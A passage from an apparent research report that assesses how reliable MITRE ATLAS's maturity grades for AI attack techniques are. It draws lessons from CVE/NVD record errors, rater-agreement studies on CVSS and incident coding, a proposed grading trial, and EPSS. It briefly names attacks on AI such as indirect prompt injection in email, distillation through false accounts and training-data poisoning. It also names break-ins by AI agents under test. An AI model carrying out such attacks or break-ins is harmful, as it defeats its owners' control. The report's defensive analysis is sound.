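| Distillation through false accounts | Account records described by Anthropic | Success in collecting answers | High for the access, lower for its effect on rival models |
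| Evasion by simple means | ID.me fraud | Harm | Very high |
| Evasion using gradients | Research on a commercial malware detector | None | Low |
| Training-data poisoning | Tay | Success | High for chatbots that learn from users, low for large models trained in advance |
| Recovery of training data | Research on GPT-2 and other models | None | Low, though use would be hard to detect |
| Break-ins by AI agents under test | Investigations by METR and Anthropic | Success | Very high that they happened, but they weren't attacks on AI and had no ordinary threat actor |

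## What do the flaws of CVE and NVD records teach?

ATLAS has graded its techniques only since September 2025, so few people have had time to check the grades. CVE and NVD are much older, and their mistakes are better known. In 2023, a harmless bug in a common download tool got a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The same year, a flaw in a popular AI framework got a label that led many scanners to skip it while attackers were using it.

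### From report to record

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the invented email assistant and wants a CVE identifier for it. The researcher asks a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to issue identifiers. CNAs include software makers, security firms and national response teams, and there were 506 of them in February 2026, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026). The CNA reserves an identifier and later publishes a record with a short description of the flaw.

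NIST's analysts may then add data to the NVD's copy, including the score, the product list and a weakness type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of kinds of programming and design mistakes. Companies that make scanners download the result and compare it with the software on their customers' computers.

An error can enter at any of these steps, and everyone further along inherits it. The person reporting the flaw may have misunderstood the code. The CNA may accept the report without testing it, and NIST's analyst may have only one sentence to base a score on.

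A CVE identifier doesn't certify that a flaw is exploitable. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) leave each CNA to decide, using its experience and judgment, whether a report describes a real vulnerability. A CNA of last resort handles products that no other CNA covers. Under the *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, it may publish a record even if the report doesn't prove that a vulnerability exists, but it adds a "Disputed" tag. This leniency is defensible because the main purpose of an identifier is to let people know that they are discussing the same reported problem.

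### The curl false alarm

curl is a free tool for transferring files over the internet. One of its settings controls how long it waits before retrying a failed transfer. In July 2019 somebody reported that an enormous number would overflow the program's counter, much as an old car's odometer returns to zero. curl would then retry after a short time instead of waiting for millions of years. The developers judged this an ordinary bug with no effect on security, and fixed it two days later.

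An anonymous person published the bug as CVE-2020-19909 on August 22, 2023, according to curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023). The developers learned about it three days later from a message to their mailing list. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023) that NIST had scored the bug 9.8 and that many other websites were repeating the score.

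Stenberg asked MITRE to reject the record. MITRE refused because it considered the overflow a real weakness that could cause too many retries, but it marked the record as disputed. NIST proposed cutting the score to 3.3. Its first assessment had described an attack that anyone on the internet could carry out, with complete loss of secrecy and control. In the revised assessment, the attacker needed an account on the victim's computer and could cause only a minor disruption.

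Stenberg's *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023) reports NIST's explanation that the record had been "particularly sparse" and that its policy is to assume the worst when information is missing. Like the rule for blank CVSS fields, this policy can make the vaguest reports look the most dangerous. Curators of a technique catalogue would repeat the mistake if they graded a technique as Realized whenever a sparse report did not rule out an attack. The McAfee ransomware case in ATLAS, which has no known attacker and no references, comes close to this. Corrections may also fail to reach every copy. PromptRiskDB already republishes ATLAS entries, so a wrong grade could remain there after MITRE corrects it.

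Formal disputes over CVE records are rare. Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Program's board, counted them in runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026). Of about 40,000 records with 2025 identifiers, 120 had the Disputed tag, and CNAs had rejected another 18 after a dispute. For 2024 the figures were 105 and 82. These counts are poor evidence of how many records are wrong, since a dispute starts only when someone who knows the software notices the record and objects.

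Records of exploitation can be wrong too, even in KEV, despite CISA's strict rules on sources. CISA listed CVE-2022-28958 in 2022. Two months later Jacob Baines of the security firm VulnCheck called it a "fake vulnerability", and CISA removed it in December 2023, according to Vumetric's *A year on, CISA realizes debunked vuln actually a dud* (2023). Any catalogue that counts failed attempts runs this risk, because an attacker can try an exploit that never worked. Its curators need to check separately whether an attack works and whether anyone has tried it.

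### How scanners missed ShadowRay

Ray is open-source software that spreads AI work across a group of computers, called a cluster. Users submit jobs through a web interface, which in 2023 required no password, so anyone who could reach it could run any program on the cluster. Security researchers reported this as a vulnerability, and it became CVE-2023-48022.

Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, disputed the record and had a reasonable case. *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argued that running users' code is what Ray is for, so a person with access to the interface gains no new power by using it. Anyscale expected customers to keep their clusters off the public internet, and it feared that a password check would give them false confidence and make them less careful about this. It fixed four other reported flaws and promised to add authentication later.

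Many customers did expose their clusters. In March 2024, Oligo Security's *ShadowRay attack AI workloads actively exploited in the wild* reported hundreds of compromised clusters. Attackers had used them to mine cryptocurrency and had access to database passwords and keys for OpenAI and Hugging Face accounts. The oldest attacker connection Oligo found dated from September 5, 2023, twelve weeks before the CVE record was published.

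The "disputed" tag meant only that people disagreed about a record. But according to Oligo, many scanners ignored disputed records, and Google's Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV) database left this one out. A hospital could scan its systems, get no warning about Ray and conclude that its cluster was safe.

Oligo sells security products, and Anyscale said it had received no reports of exploitation, according to TechTarget. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue lists ShadowRay as a real campaign, but its entry relies on Oligo for the dates, so it is hardly independent evidence. Better evidence came in December 2025, when honeypots run by the Shadowserver Foundation, a security non-profit, recorded exploitation of the flaw (GCVE, 2025). This confirms that attackers were using the method by then, but not the number of victims Oligo reported in 2024.

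The score and the Disputed tag alone would not have let a defender tell the harmless curl bug from the Ray flaw, which attackers were exploiting. CISA's score for the Ray flaw matches NIST's first score for the curl bug in every component, and both records have the tag.

The record also has a field for exploitation status, which CISA set to "poc", meaning proof of concept, on March 29, 2024. MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) still had that value after an update in December 2025, although the same record links to the ATLAS case study of the attacks. VulnCheck had already added the flaw to its own list of exploited vulnerabilities on March 26, 2024, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2023-48022*. CISA's value may have been defensible when it was set, but someone needed to revisit it. The undated grades in ATLAS can become outdated in the same way.

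The flaw was also missing from KEV in June 2025, according to *Anyscale Ray*, a page from the testing company Pentest-Tools. CISA probably left it out because KEV requires a clear remedy and Anyscale had not issued a patch. In August 2026, CISA listed a different Ray flaw and gave agencies three days to patch the software or stop using it, as The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reported. Requiring a remedy makes sense for a list that tells agencies what to fix, but the same rule in a catalogue of techniques would leave out the attacks that defenders find hardest to stop.

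### Who decides what counts as a flaw?

The disagreement over Ray continued after the attacks became public. In November 2025 VulnCheck published a second record, because a new version of Ray offered password-like tokens but left them off by default. VulnCheck withdrew the record six days later at MITRE's request. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) explains that the new record conflicted with the existing one and that the behaviour was not a valid vulnerability under "the vendor's product security model".

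Avoiding duplicates is a good reason. Deferring to the vendor is harder to defend, since *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) had described a new wave of attacks on Ray only eight days before VulnCheck published. The CVE Program's current rules allow both views, because CNAs should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it allows direct exploitation, but may exempt one that is well documented and widely known.

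Giving software makers more control would have prevented the curl mistake and made the Ray one worse. The curl project has since become a CNA, which lets it issue identifiers for its own software and keep out bogus ones. Outsiders now complain when it refuses to issue an identifier, according to Feedbagel's *Inside a CVE dispute*.

A technique catalogue can avoid much of this argument. To add ShadowRay to ATLAS, MITRE only had to decide whether attackers had used exposed clusters without permission, not whether Ray was defective. The same would be true if the maker of the invented email assistant insisted that following instructions in emails was a feature.

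### Wrong and missing fields

Other details of the Ray record are doubtful. It lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected, while GitLab's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) lists every version up to 2.49.2. A scanner that relied on the narrower list would miss a vulnerable cluster running any other version. The record also classifies the missing password check as server-side request forgery, which is odd because that term refers to tricking a server into contacting another system.

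Such errors are common enough to matter. In *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) checked the weakness types that NVD had assigned to 15,556 flaws in open-source software. They built an AI tool that read each flaw's code, repair and advisory, chose a type and then judged whether NVD's type was defensible. The tool's type matched NVD's exactly for 49.7% of the flaws. For another 31.4%, the tool judged NVD's type a reasonable alternative, often because CWE's categories overlap.

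The tool flagged 564 types, or 3.6%, as contradicting the evidence, and human reviewers confirmed 434 of them. These confirmed errors are the firmest result. The tool chose the right type in only 85 of 100 test cases, so some of the other mismatches are probably its own mistakes. The share of types flagged each year rose from roughly 1–3% in 2017–2018 to 3–6% in 2021–2026. Flagged errors were no rarer among flaws with public exploit code, so analysts don't seem to have been more accurate where accuracy mattered more.

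A frequent mistake was recording what an attacker could achieve instead of the weakness that made it possible. In one case, software reused a number that encryption requires to be unique, which could let an attacker recover a key. NVD classed this as exposure of sensitive information, so a developer searching for encryption mistakes would miss it. ATLAS curators could make the same mistake when they link an incident to techniques. If a report says only that an assistant leaked a client's bank details, a curator may record data theft correctly but still have to guess whether indirect injection caused it.

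Fields are often empty as well. *Unveiling Hidden Links Between Unseen Security Entities* (2024) found no weakness type for 25.4% of NVD's records. Where both NVD and the software company Red Hat had assigned one, they differed 44.3% of the time. Many of these differences are harmless, since one database may use a broad category and the other a narrow one within it. CVE and NVD also differ on affected versions, according to earlier research that *VulCPE* (2025) summarises. Those differences are more serious because scanners depend on the version data.

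### When evidence of attacks decides who gets good data

NIST stopped trying to analyse every record because submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. It added data to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't clear a backlog that began in early 2024. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same months of 2025.

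*Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) lists the flaws that NIST has prioritized since April 15, 2026: those in KEV, those in software the federal government uses, and those in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical. Other records still appear in the NVD, but NIST marks them as lowest priority and doesn't schedule them for analysis. It moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, though users can email to request analysis of a particular record.

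NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the submitter had supplied one. This saves work but removes a second opinion. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) found that 73% of the CNAs it compared with NVD typically differed from NVD on at least one part of the score.

When there are too few analysts, working on exploited flaws first is the right choice, but it creates a feedback loop. Suppose criminals exploit similar flaws in two companies' email assistants equally often, neither product is on the federal or critical lists, and one victim happens to report an attack on the first. CISA adds that flaw to KEV, and NIST fills in the affected versions. Scanners then find the vulnerable copies, administrators inspect them for intruders, and more reports follow. The second flaw may have no usable list of affected versions,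 so fewer people look for it and fewer attacks come to light. A year later, the records would make it look as if criminals preferred the first flaw, although the only initial difference was one early report.

In the earlier formula, good data raises *d*, the chance that someone detects and publishes an attack. The absence of a report is therefore the weakest evidence that no attack occurred for the flaws that NIST has set aside. Submitters can weaken the loop by supplying good data themselves. CISA also publishes its own assessment of exploitation for every identifier, though the Ray record shows how outdated those assessments can become.

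ATLAS's maturity filter could create a similar loop. Defenders who look only for Realized techniques will find more cases of them, so MITRE will receive more evidence for grades that are already high. It would help if curators also regularly searched for attacks that use lower-graded techniques.

A record's status can also change when no fact about the flaw has changed. By early 2026 NVD had marked 94,568 of 332,207 records as "Deferred", according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*, which warns that such flaws may still be dangerous. In April NIST began moving the records it had deferred in 2025 to "Modified After Enrichment". Both labels describe NIST's work on a record. A technique catalogue should likewise have separate labels for techniques its maintainers have not reviewed and techniques for which they looked and found no attacks.

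### AI flaws without identifiers

The CVE Program treats AI like any other technology, as members of its board explain in We Speak CVE's *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*. EchoLeak and the Ray flaws have CVE identifiers. Nobody has a complete list of AI flaws, so it is hard to estimate what share gets an identifier, but there are several reasons to expect large gaps.

Some flaws never reach a CNA. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' policies on reported flaws, found that 36% of vendors had no channel for receiving reports. Prompt injection was in scope in 71% of cases, compared with 91% for flaws defined by traditional security goals. A researcher who finds a prompt injection flaw may therefore have no way to report it to the vendor, or may be told that it is out of scope.

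The CVE rules exclude other attacks. They advise CNAs not to count the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection method as a vulnerability unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. The altered logos that fooled part of a phishing detector probably wouldn't qualify, nor would a phrase that gets past an assistant's injection filter without doing anything else. The wig fraud at ID.me and the mass collection of Claude's answers through false accounts would also fit the rules poorly. These are some of the best-documented attacks on AI systems, so a curator who searched only CVE records for evidence would miss them.

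A single AI flaw may also affect many products. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI flaws, notes that universal vulnerabilities often affect several models or providers at once. If the hidden paragraph worked on five companies' assistants, CNAs might issue five identifiers, or only one if the other four companies regarded the behaviour as a known limit of language models. The number of identifiers would depend more on the companies' policies than on how many products the attack affects.

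The specialised AI Vulnerability Database, run by volunteers and others through the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, hasn't filled the gap. Krawczyk and colleagues report that it had only 40 public vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023.

The number of CVE records may keep growing while coverage of AI doesn't improve. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) explains that AI tools are best at finding memory errors in ordinary software, because a crash confirms the flaw with almost no effort. There is seldom such a simple test for prompt injection, so a person often has to decide whether the assistant did something its owner wouldn't have wanted.

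### Techniques have no patches

A software flaw belongs to particular versions of a product, so the vendor can patch it and a scanner can check whether a customer has installed the patch. Nobody can patch indirect prompt injection as a whole. Even an assistant that blocks the hidden paragraph may obey it again when its vendor switches to a new model. A catalogue therefore can't mark a technique as fixed in general, but it could record which products an attack worked on and when.

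A CNA can reject a whole CVE record if the report behind it turns out to be false. But if a report of a prompt injection attack is false, a catalogue of AI attack techniques should remove only that case, because the technique may still work and other people may have used it. The catalogue can do this only if it shows which cases support each grade.

Nobody owns a technique, so no company can block its entry by calling it a product design choice. But techniques also have no equivalent of the curl developers, who recognised their own bug from one sentence and had a strong reason to object. Errors in ATLAS may therefore last longer unless MITRE invites the researchers and companies in its case studies to challenge them.

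NIST's lack of capacity is the problem least likely to apply to ATLAS. ATLAS had 178 entries in July 2026, whereas NIST analysed nearly 42,000 records in a year. If reviewing the evidence for one ATLAS entry took half a working day, one person could review them all in 89 working days. MITRE can therefore explain and date every grade, which NIST could not do for every software flaw.

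## Do trained people give the same case the same grade?

If two curators would grade the same evidence differently, the grade depends partly on who assigned it, even if it comes with a date and an explanation. Researchers test for this by having several people grade the same cases independently and comparing their answers. Nobody appears to have published such a test of ATLAS's maturity grades. The closest evidence comes from CVSS scores, AI incident databases and studies in which people matched attack reports to ATT&CK techniques.

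### Why 90% agreement can be poor

Suppose two raters sort 100 techniques into realized and not realized:

| | Second rater: realized | Second rater: not realized |
|---|---|---|
| **First rater: realized** | 5 | 5 |
| **First rater: not realized** | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 of the 100, so their percentage agreement is 90%. But they would agree on most techniques even if their answers were unrelated, because each answers "not realized" nine times out of ten. Both would say "realized" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of techniques and "not realized" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, which makes 82% agreement by chance.

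Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These two raters achieved less than half of the possible improvement over chance. If they each published a catalogue, both would list ten realized techniques but share only five. A defender who prepared only for realized attacks would prepare for a rather different set depending on which catalogue they used.

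Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If both raters had called half the techniques realized and still disagreed on ten, kappa would be 0.80. With 38% realized, the share in ATLAS in July 2026, 90% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.79. A high kappa is harder to reach when one label is rare, but it is still possible. In *AiCEF* (2022), two people sorted 24,594 terms from incident reports and agreed that 21,416 were irrelevant, yet their kappa was 0.98.

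There is no single standard for a good kappa. Many researchers use a scale by Landis and Koch, on which anything from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Klaus Krippendorff set a stricter standard for alpha, a related statistic he devised that works with more than two raters and with missing answers. He held that an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. Researchers can therefore describe the same result of 0.70 as good or doubtful, depending on which standard they use.

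A small test also leaves the level of agreement very uncertain. For the 100 techniques above, an approximate 95% interval for kappa runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used a version of kappa to compare an expert ranking of AI risks with a ranking based on incidents. Kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be no better than chance. That study compared two sources of evidence, though, not two people reading the same case.

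### What CVSS users disagreed about

In version 3.1 of CVSS, a person answers eight questions about a flaw, such as how close an attacker has to be and whether a user has to take part. A formula turns the answers into a score, which falls into a severity band from None to Critical. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) asked 196 people who used CVSS in their work to score four flaws each from a set of eight. They had used the system for 6.5 years on average.

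The researchers concentrated on three questions that experienced users had described as difficult:

| Question | Flaw | Most common answer | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can the attack come from? | Malicious PDF opened in Google Chrome | Network, about 70% | Local, about 30% |
| | Malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat | Local, about 60% | Network, about 40% |
| | Banking app that doesn't verify its server | Network, about 60% | Adjacent network, nearly 30% |
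| Must a user take part? | Web attack through a malicious link | Yes, 76% | No, 24% |
| | Web attack stored on a site | Yes, 58% | No, 42% |
| Does the damage spread beyond the flawed component? | Five different flaws | No, about 60% | Yes, about 40% |

The two PDF flaws seem almost identical, but CVSS's official examples treat Acrobat as local software that opens a document and classify the Chrome attack as coming from the network. For the attack stored on a website, the examples count visiting the page as taking part. Many participants disagreed, because the victim does nothing unusual. The invented email assistant raises the same problem, since it is unclear whether a customer takes part in the attack by asking for a summary of the inbox.

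The question of whether damage spreads, which CVSS calls Scope, had the worst results. The split was nearly the same for all five flaws, as if their details hardly mattered. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." The official answer is yes for two of the five flaws, and a majority vote would have gotten both wrong. When a question is badly worded, adding more raters can make a wrong answer look well supported.

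The choice of statistic also affected how serious the disagreement appeared. Wunder and colleagues used Finn's coefficient, which was moderate for the banking app (0.75) but poor for the Chrome flaw (0.33), although the answers were about equally divided in both cases. The banking app scored higher because "network" and "adjacent network" are neighbouring values on the CVSS scale, so confusing them lowers the coefficient only slightly. ATLAS's grades are also ordered, so a similar statistic would give little weight to disagreements between Demonstrated and Realized, even though these matter most to a defender who filters the catalogue for Realized techniques.

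Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of their original flaws, mixed with two that were new to them. Of the 59, 68% put at least one original flaw in a different severity band. In total, 51 of the 118 repeated ratings changed, and the share of people who changed their rating ranged from about 34% to 56% depending on the flaw. The flaws were the same, so some of the disagreement between people is probably inconsistency within each person.

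### Why they disagreed, and why they still use CVSS

Wunder and colleagues mostly blame the scoring system. Its guidance is spread across three documents, and about 30% of participants had never read any of it. CVSS defines "availability" as covering a component's performance and operation but not its data, and 57% of participants wrongly included the data when tested on the definition.

Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy. People who used the official documents while scoring were more accurate, as were those who answered more of the test questions correctly. The result for document use is weak evidence that making everyone consult the documents would help, because careful people may be more likely to consult them. All the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation in accuracy.

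Some participants also worked backwards from the score they wanted. Two of the eight cases were security weaknesses that help an attacker but do no damage alone, such as a server that reveals its software version. Under CVSS, such weaknesses should score None, but more than 90% of the ratings were higher. One participant admitted arbitrarily choosing "physical" access to force a low score. A curator of attack techniques could similarly call a doubtful case an incident because the technique seems dangerous.

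Even so, at least three quarters of the participants considered CVSS useful, and more than 70% wanted to keep using it. Most knew that scores depend on who calculates them. They valued a common way to explain severity to customers, and one liked CVSS "for the questions it asks" but disliked the scoring. That position is reasonable, because two analysts who disagree about a score can compare their eight answers and see where they differ, which they couldn't do if each had written only "high".

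These results probably overstate how often CVSS users disagree. The researchers chose difficult questions, and participants worked from short descriptions without the knowledge they would usually have. But the ATLAS grades that most need testing are also difficult, and ATLAS curators often have only a short public report to work from.

### Experts can be accurate and still disagree

In *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments*, Allodi and colleagues (2018) tested whether better-trained raters assess vulnerabilities more accurately. They recruited 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 security students and 19 security professionals. After an introductory seminar on CVSS, each participant had 90 minutes to assess 30 vulnerabilities from short descriptions. The researchers compared the answers with those of the group that maintains CVSS.

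People with security training or experience had about 30% to 60% lower odds of making a mistake than students without either, depending on the question. The professionals weren't clearly better than the security students, except in judging whether a user had to take part. Large mistakes were uncommon in all three groups. This suggests that trained students could do some of the grading for a catalogue, although none of the participants had used this version of CVSS before, and regular practice might give professionals an advantage.

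The study measured accuracy, which is different from agreement. In one example, a flaw in Windows software for fax cover pages, a security student and a professional each got six of seven answers right, but they made different mistakes and so disagreed on two. An untrained student got all seven wrong and was confident in the assessment. Two raters can also agree perfectly because they misunderstand a rule in the same way.

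### Why a good formula doesn't make raters agree

NIST published a much more favourable result for CVSS. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the formula's scores match the judgement of the people who maintain it. Twelve maintainers compared the severity of 66 ready-made sets of answers to the eight questions. These sets covered 90% of the vulnerabilities in the NVD.

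The researchers merged the 12 rankings by a vote, then found the scores closest to CVSS's own that fit the merged ranking. These scores differed from CVSS's by an average of 0.13 points and at most 0.40. The CVSS formula put 65 of the 66 sets in the severity band that the merged ranking implied. This is good evidence that the formula does what its maintainers want.

The study doesn't show that two people would give the same flaw the same score, because nobody in it scored a flaw. The maintainers started with the eight answers already filled in, and Wunder and colleagues found the disagreement in those answers. If one analyst marks the Chrome attack as local and another marks it as coming from the network, the formula will correctly calculate two different scores.

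The vote also removed disagreement before the researchers tested the formula. If four maintainers thought A was worse than B, four thought the opposite and two considered them equal, A and B tied in the merged ranking. Before the rankings were merged, any two maintainers disagreed on an average of 22.5% of pairs, and ranked 14.4% of pairs in opposite order. One maintainer repeated the exercise and differed from their own first ranking on 27.9% of pairs. Another had ranked everything backwards by mistake, which the researchers noticed only because that ranking conflicted with the others on 82% of pairs.

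ATLAS could have the same problem. MITRE's curators could correctly apply the rule that one incident makes a technique Realized and still disagree about which cases are incidents.

### Agreement about AI incidents

People who classify AI incidents face a task closer to ATLAS's, because they have to decide what happened from incomplete public reports. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children. Two coders tested the method by independently classifying a random sample of 150 incidents before discussing any. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode, the main way the system or the people around it failed.

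The coders also flagged incidents where a serious outcome was plausible but the reports didn't confirm whether the harm had fully happened. Kappa for these worst-case flags was 0.58. This judgement is the closest of the three to deciding whether an attack is realized, and it had the lowest figure, though the comparison is rough because the flags used a different statistic. By Krippendorff's standard, none of the three results supports firm conclusions, and the researchers treat their findings about failure modes as provisional.

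The coders had particular trouble telling improper use from malicious use. The same distinction separates a researcher who enters a system without permission from a criminal who does. MITRE treated the Clearview AI and OpenClaw break-ins differently, which suggests that the distinction is hard to apply in ATLAS too.

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) report that repeatedly revising the definitions, examples and procedures for one of the database's classification schemes reduced differences between annotators but didn't remove them. They attribute part of the remaining differences to annotators' personal and cultural experiences. In another of the database's schemes, annotators mark each fact as "known" or "potential" and record the supporting text and their reasoning. An editor could use these records to see whether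 two annotators had relied on different reports or interpreted the same one differently, though the records wouldn't prevent disagreements.

Much higher agreement is possible when the categories are clear and the raters know the systems. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), two people used a draft rulebook to label about a fifth of 156 service failures, discussed their disagreements and revised the rules. Engineers then used the revised rulebook to assign each failure to one of four causes. A second, independent labelling of 31 failures matched the first about 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. Raw agreement was about the same in the example with a kappa of 0.44, but chance matches were much less likely here. The test was small, and finding the cause of a service failure is probably easier than judging a stranger's intent from a news article.

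### Matching reports to ATT&CK techniques

Someone has to decide which techniques a case involved before it can support a grade. Several teams have tested how well people agree on this for ATT&CK. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers checked 147 existing links between 25 reports and ATT&CK techniques, and their agreement had a weighted kappa of 0.67. Checking a suggested technique is probably easier than choosing one from a list of more than 200.

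*Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026) used that harder task, in which annotators assigned techniques to individual sentences. The average kappa across 114 techniques was 0.68, and 49 of them scored below 0.7. People can therefore often disagree on many techniques even when the average is respectable, so a catalogue's maintainers should test agreement separately on important or disputed entries.

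*CTI2TTP* (2026) reports a higher kappa, 0.76, for its main dataset. It also reports F1 scores, averaged across techniques, of 78% and 81% on its two datasets. F1 ignores the many cases in which both people agree that a technique is absent, so the two raters in the worked example would score only 50% on realized techniques, despite agreeing on 90% of all techniques.

Some agreement scores may leave out findings that only one annotator recorded. In *CTI-HAL* (2025), two annotators read a report about a phishing campaign attributed to the hacking group APT29. One made 22 annotations and the other made 19. By one matching method, they had 11 in common and agreed on eight of those, for an alpha of 0.67. That figure seems to ignore the 19 annotations that only one of them made. For a catalogue of attacks, these could be the most serious disagreements, because one curator would record a use of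 a technique that the other had missed.

Training probably explains part of the disagreement. One expert annotated all of *AnnoCTR* (2024), another collection of threat reports, and a second person annotated nine documents as a check. The second person had too little time for full training and marked none of the attackers' tools. The researchers expect that more training would have improved agreement.

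Curators who agree on the technique may still disagree on the grade, because they also have to decide whether the person responsible was a threat actor and whether the event was a real incident. Suppose two curators agree 90% of the time on each of these three judgements. If their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all three in about 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A technique with five solid incidents would stay Realized if the curators disagreed about one of them, but a technique with only one incident could lose the grade.

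### A trial for ATLAS grades

MITRE could test its grades with 12 raters: four ATLAS contributors, four outside threat analysts and four graduate students with security training. The raters should not be people who wrote the rules, because writers know what they meant even when the text is unclear. CERT/CC's pilot test of SSVC had this weakness, since the people who wrote SSVC also rated the nine vulnerabilities.

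Half of each group, chosen at random, would use only the one-sentence definitions that MITRE published in September 2025. The other half would also get a rulebook with examples of failed attacks, break-ins by researchers and criminal tools for sale. Comparing the two halves would show whether the rulebook improves agreement.

The raters would grade three sets of cases:

- **80 techniques chosen at random** from the catalogue, to estimate agreement on ATLAS as a whole.
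- **20 difficult techniques**, including those that depend on the Amazon Q attack, the Skynet malware or the sale of ProKYC.
- **10 invented cases** with settled facts, such as the theft from the accountant's client and the same email stopped by a filter. The organisers would write down the correct grades under the rulebook in advance, so that they could measure accuracy as well as agreement.

For each case, all the raters would read the same reports, with the same cut-off date and without seeing MITRE's grade. CERT/CC also gave all raters the same evidence in its pilot. Otherwise, one rater might find a news article that another had missed, and the trial would partly measure how well people search. At 15 minutes per case, each rater would need about 28 hours.

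Before choosing a grade, raters would record whether the reports describe the technique, who used it, whether the system's owner had given permission and whether the attack worked. If raters disagreed on a grade, the organisers could identify which of these questions caused the disagreement. Each rater would grade 20 of the cases again several months later, to test whether they give the same grades.

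For the random set, a reasonable pass mark is an alpha of at least 0.80 on whether a technique is Realized, with the lower end of the 95% interval above 0.67. When one rater chooses Realized, another should also choose it at least 85% of the time. The two raters in the worked example would fail both tests. Eighty cases should be just about enough. A single pair of raters who agreed 90% of the time would have a kappa of about 0.79, plus or minus 0.14, and six raters in each half would narrow that range somewhat.

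If alpha fell between 0.67 and 0.80, MITRE could keep publishing the grades but call them provisional. If it were lower, MITRE should rewrite the questions that caused the most disagreement and repeat the trial with new cases and new raters, because the original raters might remember the answers. The difficult set needs no pass mark. If the raters split evenly on whether Amazon Q makes a technique Realized, MITRE would need to decide whether failed attacks count before asking anyone to grade the case again.

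## Can a catalogue predict which attacks will become real?

ATLAS's grades would describe only the past even if every rater agreed on them. A hospital planning next year's security budget would also want to know which of the 92 Demonstrated entries attackers will use next. In software security, a model called EPSS addresses a similar question by estimating the probability that each published vulnerability will be exploited in the next 30 days. It ranks software flaws fairly well, but much of the data it relies on doesn't exist for AI techniques.

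### How EPSS works

EPSS starts with records of attempts to exploit particular flaws, which security companies and non-profits collect from sensors on many networks. *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV* (Parla, 2024) reports that the records for version 3 came from Fortinet, AlienVault, Shadowserver and GreyNoise. Because the records count attempts, a flaw can be recorded as attacked even if every attempt hit a machine that was already patched.

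The developers then train a model to find features that exploited flaws have in common. Version 3 had 1,477 inputs. Most (1,096) only identify the vendor, while 188 give the type of weakness and 147 record words in the flaw's description. Far fewer concern attackers' tools or interest, with three for public exploit code, four for scanners and hacking tools, and three for discussion on Twitter. The model is a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it.

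Suppose the flaw in the invented email assistant gets a CVE identifier. At first the model has little more than the vendor, the type of weakness and a short description, and it might give the flaw a score of 1%. Scores change daily, and if somebody adds working code for the attack to Metasploit, a free toolkit for breaking into systems, this one might rise to 30%. If the model is accurate, then over the next 30 days sensors will record attempts to exploit about 30 of every 100 flaws with that score.

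EPSS deliberately leaves out whether sensors have recorded earlier attacks on a flaw. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) reports that the developers found this input made the model give too much weight to past attacks and worsened its predictions. The EPSS documentation therefore advises users to trust evidence of exploitation over the score. EPSS doesn't exclude all such evidence, though, because Parla's list of its inputs includes whether a flaw appears in KEV.

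### Coverage, efficiency and effort

The developers test EPSS by comparing its scores with the attacks that sensors record over the next 30 days. *Coverage* is the share of exploited flaws that a rule flagged in advance. *Efficiency* is the share of flagged flaws that attackers went on to exploit. *Effort* is the share of all flaws that the rule flags, so higher effort means more repair work.

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares two rules in these terms. The company helps develop EPSS and released version 4 in March 2025, using evidence of about 12,000 vulnerabilities exploited each month. The first rule is to fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more. The second uses an EPSS threshold chosen to give roughly the same coverage.

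| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | About 6% |
| EPSS version 4 | 6% | About 75% | 47% |

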